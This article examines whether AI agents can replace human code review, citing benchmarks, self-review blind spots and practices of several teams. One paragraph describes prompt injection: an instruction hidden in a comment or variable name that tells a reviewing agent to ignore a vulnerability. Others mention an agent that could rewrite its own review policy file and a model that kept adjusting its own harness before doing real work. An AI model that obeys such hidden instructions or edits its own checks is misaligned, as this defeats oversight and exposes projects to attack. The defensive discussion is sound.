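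The public part of the test has 1,000 bugs. Human reviewers caught half of them before the merge and missed the other half. The best agent, which used Claude Opus 5, mentioned the bug in its top five comments in 71.9% of cases. An older model, Opus 4.6, did so in 47.7%. Opus 5 found 79.6% of the bugs that people had caught and 64.2% of those they had missed. Each review cost about $3 and took about ten minutes.

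The 64.2% is impressive because all of those bugs had got past a project's normal review. Yang and colleagues also calculate that people and the agent together would catch 82.1%, compared with 50% for people alone. But the 50% doesn't measure how good human reviewers are, because the test was built with equal numbers of bugs that reviewers had caught and missed. The test also can't include bugs that nobody has found.

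On 800 further bugs from two large private repositories, the AI reviewers' performance dropped by up to 25.5%. Fewer of those bugs were visible in the changed lines, which explains about a fifth of the gap. Some of the rest may be due to training data, since a model could have seen a public project's later fixes but not a private company's. The AI reviewers also did worse on large changes. At He's company, AI-labelled pull requests had a median of 66 changed lines, compared with 41 for the others, so AI reviewers may do worst on some of the code where they are most needed.

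### False alarms

Opus 5 made about six comments per review, and the test checked only whether one of them described the known bug. The others could have been useful, trivial or wrong. *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026) reports that language models tend to criticise correct code too much, and that more elaborate instructions can make this worse.

In the public projects that Zhong and colleagues studied, developers adopted 16.6% of the code suggestions made by AI agents and 56.5% of those made by people. An ignored suggestion isn't necessarily bad, since developers may find it easier to ignore a machine than a colleague. By contrast, the company Beko reported that 73.8% of automated comments were resolved. But *AI Code Review Requires Revision-Aware Evidence of Concern Resolution* (2026) cautions that a comment can be marked "resolved" in the review tool without anybody having repaired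 the code.

False alarms take up reviewers' time, and so do accurate comments about minor problems. Yang and colleagues cite a controlled study in which expert developers used reviews written by a language model. The reviews increased the number of minor problems the experts found, but not the number of serious ones, and didn't help them finish sooner.

### Do AI reviewers share the author's blind spots?

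If the same model writes and reviews a change, it may make the same mistake twice. *Articulate but Wrong* (2026) tested this by having ten models modernise old code and then judge whether their new version still behaved the same way. In 262 cases it didn't, and the model approved its own faulty version in 83 of them (31.7%). Five models missed almost none of their own errors, while the other five missed between 20% and 100%. Models that made fewer errors weren't reliably better at catching them.

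Using a different model as the reviewer can make results worse. In *Cross-Model LLM Code Review*, Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave two models 116 programming-contest problems to solve. A reviewer then read each program without running it and returned either the original or a corrected version.

| Author | Reviewer | Correct before review | Faulty programs fixed | Correct programs broken | Correct after review |
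|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Claude Opus 4.7 | 106 | 3 | 3 | 106 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.5 | 106 | 3 | 13 | 96 |
| GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.5 | 83 | 21 | 6 | 98 |
| GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.7 | 83 | 26 | 5 | 104 |

GPT-5.5 fixed 21 of its own 33 faulty programs, so a model can find and fix some of its own mistakes. Claude's ten faulty programs were harder to fix, and GPT-5.5 fixed no more of them than Claude did. In this experiment, the reviewer's ability mattered more than whether it was a different model. In a real project, running the tests again would probably catch many of the programs that the reviewer broke. Contest problems are also short and self-contained, unlike most changes to a large program.

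There is some evidence that different models notice different things. Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of code and text written by one model. Two reviews by that model found 42.7% of the errors, while one review by that model and one by an outside model together found 56.7%. However, the mixed pair wasn't significantly better than two reviews by the outside model, so the gain may have come from the outside model being a better reviewer. The study has a single author, who had to discard some of the data because its origin was uncertain.

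Osmani describes an engineer who ran four commercial AI reviewers on 146 pull requests. Of the places that got a comment, 93.4% were flagged by only one tool. Osmani takes this as a reason to use several tools, since each seems to catch problems that the others miss. But false alarms would also produce little overlap, because tools that are wrong at random will rarely flag the same line.

AI agents rarely reviewed agent-written code in the projects that Zhong and colleagues studied. The researchers found 928 conversations in which an agent did so, and in 872 of them it was reviewing its own code.

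## Whether review after commit can work for coding agents

Three teams have described letting some agent-written code into trunk before a person has read it. After the commit, they rely on testing the code, using it and fixing problems, so they are closer to dropping human review of those changes than to postponing it as Apache does.

### OpenAI, Wyvern and Claude Code

*Harness engineering* (Lopopolo, 2026) describes a product that a small team at OpenAI started in August 2025. The company's coding agent, Codex, writes every line of its code, including the tests. After five months the product had about a million lines of code and 1,500 merged pull requests. Codex reviews its own change, asks other agents to review it, revises it until they approve it, and often merges it too. People may review a pull request but don't have to, and few checks can block a merge.

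Lopopolo's reason is that "corrections are cheap, and waiting is expensive" when agents produce far more than people can attend to. He adds that the same approach would be irresponsible for a team with low output. By his figures, three engineers averaged 3.5 pull requests each per day, or about ten in total. Three people could read that many if the changes were small, but a million lines in 1,500 pull requests is an average of more than 600 lines each.

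Hundreds of OpenAI staff and some outside testers have used the product. Lopopolo estimates that the team built it in a tenth of the time it would have taken by hand, but he gives no rate of defects, reverts or incidents.

The programmer Steve Yegge removed even the tests that ran before commit. He runs about forty agents around the clock on Wyvern, an online game he has been writing for 25 years. They make about 175 commits a day, and each build takes half an hour. Danjou recounts in *Steve Yegge Deleted the Wrong Thing* that Yegge first used a merge queue with batches of ten, and that the queue grew to 166 waiting changes. If just 2% of changes were faulty and the queue retested failed batches one change at a time, it would need about 49 builds a day, but only 48 half-hour builds can run one after another in a day.

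Yegge now lets about a hundred changes collect, puts 120 to 150 on trunk together and sends a group of agents to repair whatever breaks. LinearB, a software company, also describes him as pushing code straight to trunk. A broken trunk does him little harm because nobody else works on the game. Danjou points out that a second team using that trunk would experience the breakage as an outage. His article doesn't include the number of faults that reach players.

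The team behind Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, kept its checks but gave most of the reading to Claude, which also writes about 90% of the code. Wang (2026), in *How the Claude Code team does code review*, describes the steps. Before a pull request exists, Claude runs the tests and a second agent reads the diff afresh. Once it is open, some agents look for bugs, others vote on each finding, and a separate review looks for security flaws. Any unresolved finding blocks the merge. A classifier then decides how many people must approve the change. The Japanese technology site @IT, in *「まだPRで疲弊してるの？」*, lists the levels:

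| Risk | Examples | Human approvals |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Documentation, wording, internal features, additions behind a flag | None |
| Medium | Ordinary product changes, and sensitive areas such as caching and the automatic updater | One |
| High | The riskiest code, and a few cases that always need two people | Two |

From June to September 2026 the team's merged pull requests more than doubled, while the share it had to revert fell by more than 40%. If merges had exactly doubled and the revert rate had fallen by exactly 40%, the number of reverts would still have risen by a fifth. The lower rate is encouraging, but like the revert figures from He's company, it doesn't prove that the code has fewer faults. Anthropic also sells a version of this review system.

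### What the human projects relied on

CTR worked at Apache and Subversion under several conditions:

- the author had a record of good changes
- the changes were small and mostly independent
- people read the commits
- the author was around to answer questions and make repairs
- reverting was cheap
- somebody checked the software before its release

Agents can meet some of these conditions more easily than people can, but they make it much harder for people to read the commits.

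### Track records and new models

An agent can make as many changes in a week as a volunteer makes in a year, so it could build a record quickly. The Claude Code team built one for its AI reviewer, as team member Cat Wu explained to Willison (2026) in *A Fireside Chat with Cat and Thariq from the Claude Code team*. At first, people reviewed every change. Once the AI reviewer was catching all the issues in changes to certain files, the team stopped requiring human review for those files. This took more than six months, and people still review changes to the core of the product. After an incident, the team adds the pull request responsible to a test set to make sure later versions of the reviewer catch the fault.

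"All the issues" can only mean all the issues somebody had found. People who still read those files could notice what the AI reviewer missed, but once they stop reading them, the team learns of a miss only when something goes wrong.

An Apache committer rarely changes much overnight, but a new model can change an agent enough to make its track record misleading. Willison (2026) quotes Yegge as saying that Gas Town, his system for running many agents at once, worked brilliantly up to Claude Opus 4.6 but stopped working well with 4.7, which always tried to adjust Gas Town itself before starting real work. This is one person's experience, and Gas Town had other problems.

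The Claude Code team reruns its tests before it adopts a new model. The tests should show whether an old failure has come back, but they may miss a recurring mistake that no earlier model made. A cautious team could treat a new model like a newcomer at Apache and review all its changes until it has a track record.

### Small changes and repeated mistakes

A team can tell agents to divide their work into pieces as small as it likes. Lopopolo's team split large goals into smaller pieces, but its pull requests still averaged hundreds of lines. Some work is hard to review in small pieces, such as Anthropic's rewrite of Bun, a program that runs JavaScript, in the language Rust. According to Willison, Anthropic apparently began shipping Claude Code on the new version to everyone in June 2026. Thariq Shihipar of the Claude Code team told Willison that such rewrites are now a good idea if the project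 has a good test suite. Shihipar said the new Bun "works great" but gave no defect figures.

Even small changes by separate agents aren't fully independent, because the agents may run the same model and copy the same code. Lopopolo found that Codex repeated patterns already in the repository, including poor ones. His team used to spend every Friday cleaning up the results. If thirty changes copy a bad example before anyone notices, reverting the original change doesn't remove the copies.

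Corrections can spread quickly too. Lopopolo's team wrote its preferences down as rules and had agents regularly search the code for violations. A person can review most of the resulting repairs in less than a minute. The rules also apply to every later change, without the reminders that people need.

### Who reads the commits

Reading changes after they are committed would take as long as reading them before. If Yegge spent ten minutes on each of the 175 commits from one day, he would need 29 hours to read them. Anthropic's main repository, which is separate from Claude Code's, took in about 2,500 changes a day in May 2026 and more than 30,000 a day in September. At five minutes each, reading 30,000 changes a day would be a full-time job for more than 300 people.

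Human reviewers may also know the code less well when agents write most of it. InfoQ's *Anthropic Says Nobody Needs a Mental Model of Claude Code* (2026) reports the Claude Code team's claim that nobody has a complete picture of the code. Nobody knew all of Geronimo either, but each of its developers specialised in a part. A team whose agents write most of the code may have no such specialists unless it appoints them, as the Claude Code team has for its most important code.

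AI reviewers can read every commit, but the best one in Yang and colleagues' test missed more than a quarter of the known bugs in public projects.

### Repairs and reverts

Agents are good at answering reviewers promptly. Help Net Security reports in *Claude Ship gives AI a seat on both sides of code review* (2026) that Anthropic launched a set of tools in November 2026 that includes an agent called PR Steward. It repairs failing tests, resolves merge conflicts and responds to reviewers' comments, and after each update it explains what it changed and how to undo it. Osmani (2026) writes in *A practical guide to shipping with Claude Code* that by the time an author returns to a pull request, an agent may already have dealt with a problem the reviewer found. InfoQ mentions one pull request that went through more than fifty rounds of review overnight. Few people would have the patience for that,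 but so many rounds may also mean that the change was poor to begin with.

These repairs happen before the merge. After the merge, the agent may have finished its task and no longer have the details. Danjou argues that this makes Yegge's method laborious, because the agents Yegge sends to repair trunk have to work out what up to 150 earlier changes were meant to do. Danjou would prefer a merge queue that returns each failure to the responsible agent before the merge, but he admits that nobody has built one.

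A team can preserve some of that information. Lopopolo's team keeps its plans for complex work in the repository, with logs of progress and decisions. An agent or human reviewer can read them a week later to learn why the code looks as it does.

An agent can also prepare a revert quickly, but later commits accumulate quickly too. Most first replies in the email archives came within 13 hours, and in that time Yegge's agents would make about 95 more commits. Most would probably affect other parts of the game, but a few might depend on the change he wants to remove.

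A check before release is easier to keep, because it doesn't depend on who wrote the code. New behaviour in Claude Code usually goes to Anthropic's staff first, behind a flag, and then to the public in two stages. The staff will notice a crash or an annoying feature, but they are much less likely to notice a flaw like the path traversal bug in Apache, which ordinary use didn't trigger.

### What waiting costs when the author is a machine

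Apache adopted commit-then-review to save its volunteers' time. An agent waiting for a review can start another task and return to the first if someone has stored what it needs to know.

This weakens the case for committing first. In the worked comparison, even when reviewers read everything, CTR saved time only if more than six minutes per change were lost to waiting. Agents may also make repairs quicker. If undoing a fault took 20 minutes of people's time instead of 120, the threshold would fall to one minute. Even then, if five minutes per change were lost to waiting, reviewers would have to read about 96% of the changes for CTR to save time.

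Waiting for review can still hold up the people who use the agents or need their work. Danjou sometimes has seven Claude sessions running at once, and says that his output is limited by how much he can review before switching between them exhausts him. Committing first would clear his queue only if he skipped the reviews or did them later. The case for committing first is stronger when a fix is urgent, because users have to live with the fault until the fix is in.

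Other agents may also need the change while it waits for review. They can build on its branch before it reaches trunk, but they may have to redo their work if a reviewer rejects it. Redoing it mostly wastes computing time, which may matter less than a human developer losing a day of work.

### Monperrus's case against human review

In *The End of Code Review*, Monperrus, a researcher at KTH in Stockholm, argues that most changes no longer need a human reviewer. He bases his argument on existing studies rather than a new experiment.

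He starts with the purposes of review, which include finding defects, enforcing a style and spreading knowledge, and argues that agents can serve all of them at lower cost. Besides the diff that a person reads, an agent can consult the full files, the tests and the history of every function the change affects.

Monperrus considers human review of agent-written code a dead end. The code looks plausible and the tests pass, so reviewers approve it without much scrutiny, and their queue grows as the agents speed up. Developers at large organisations already spend 10 to 15% of their working hours on review. As AI reviewers improve, they leave fewer defects for people to find, but people's time costs as much as before. He believes the cost of human review already exceeds its benefit for routine changes.

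The growth in silent approvals at He's company supports his complaint about superficial review. Simon Willison, who writes about coding agents, is also sceptical of relying on people to read code, and says on his weblog that reading every line has never been the most effective way to check a change.

Monperrus has less support for the claim that the balance has already shifted toward agents. He calls for a controlled comparison of the defects that agents and people find, and acknowledges that without one, claims about which is better rest on indirect evidence. Much of his own evidence comes from SWE-bench, but the maintainers in METR's study would have rejected about half of the agents' changes that passed the benchmark's tests. Yang and colleagues' results bear more directly on what human review adds. Half the bugs in their public test were ones that human reviewers had caught before the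 merge, and the best AI reviewer missed about a fifth of that half.

His proposal is more modest than his title, because people would still approve high-risk changes, new kinds of architecture, and regulated code for which a named person must be legally accountable.

### Shared blind spots, hidden instructions and lost understanding

Monperrus accepts that an AI reviewer may overlook the same mistakes that a similar model makes when writing code. *Claude Reviewing Claude* (paddo, 2026) makes this objection to the Claude Code team's process, in which every AI reviewer is Claude. In the blogger's own logs, a second model reviewed 51 changes that Claude had passed and found a serious bug in 29 of them. This is a good reason to try a second model, but another review by Claude might have found some of those bugs too. A second model might also help more or less often on other people's code.

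Monperrus suggests that several different agents should have to agree before a change enters the codebase. That could catch more faults, but each extra reviewer may also raise false alarms.

An attacker could also try to manipulate the reviewer by putting an instruction to ignore a vulnerability in a comment or variable name. Researchers call this prompt injection, and Monperrus says that nobody has a complete defence. This risk matters most to projects that accept code from strangers. If an agent approved those patches in place of a human committer, the attacker would only have to fool the agent.

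Another objection is that people learn from reviewing. Willison quotes the programmer Armin Ronacher, who argues that some of the slowness of working together was useful. To change a colleague's storage code, a developer usually had to read it and ask questions, which showed both of them whether they still agreed on how the system worked. Monperrus replies that agents can explain any part of the code on demand. He concedes that teams may lose informal conversations and suggests replacing them with pair programming and mentoring.

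Danjou adds that a reviewer should ask whether a change is worth making. His example is a correct clean-up of a feature that the company will cancel next quarter. An AI reviewer might spot the problem if it had the company's plans. Lopopolo likewise says that Codex can't use a decision that exists only in a chat or in people's heads.

### Review before commit, by risk

Even Monperrus wants a person to approve some changes, so the practical problem is choosing which ones. Danjou would merge routine dependency updates automatically if they pass the tests and a security scan, and would spot-check changes that reorganise code without altering what it does. Reviewers would then have more time for changes that alter behaviour, affect shared interfaces or are hard to undo.

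Claude Ship lets a team write such a policy in a file in its repository. Anthropic advises most customers to start in observe-only mode before they require Claude's approval. A team can use that period to compare Claude's decisions with those of its own reviewers. The team should also require a person to approve any change to the policy file, because otherwise an agent could rewrite its own policy, much as Chromium's contributors could once make themselves owners.

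The main danger is that the classifier will rate a harmful change as low-risk. Meta's earlier risk model would have done this with many of the changes that caused outages. If nobody later reads the changes rated low-risk, the team may not find out how often its classifier is wrong.

### Random samples after commit

One way to check changes that went in without human review is to have people read a random sample of them, which would be a limited form of commit-then-review. For example, if agents commit 1,000 low-risk changes a week, a reviewer might read 50 chosen at random and notice half of the faults in them.

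| Changes with the same fault | Chance that the reviewer finds it that week |
|---|---|
| 1 | 2.5% |
| 10 | 22% |
| 50 | 72% |

Reviewing a sample of changes rarely catches an isolated mistake. It is much better at finding mistakes that agents repeat, so their tendency to copy errors makes those errors easier to discover. Once a reviewer has found one example, an agent can search for the rest.

Reviewing a random sample also lets a team estimate an upper limit on the rate of serious faults, which revert rates don't. If a reviewer reads 300 random changes and finds no serious fault, the team can be about 95% confident that fewer than 1% of changes contain one that the reviewer would recognise. At 1,000 changes a week, that could still mean up to ten faulty changes. The team should start a new sample after a change of model.

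### A human check at release

A reader of Kent Beck's newsletter on software development proposed letting everyone commit without review, recording which commits have been reviewed, and releasing only those. But commits build on one another. If nobody has reviewed the seventh of 100 commits, the team must either release only the first six or remove the seventh and anything that depends on it. With hundreds of commits a day, changes would queue for review before release instead of before reaching trunk. The method suits software with infrequent releases better than a website that deploys every hour.

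A team that releases often could instead use a feature flag to keep an agent's new feature switched off until a person has reviewed it. The reviewer could read the finished feature once rather than read, say, forty commits, including code that later commits replaced. But the finished diff might still be thousands of lines long. The flag also protects users only from the code it controls, so a change to a shared function would still need review before it went live.
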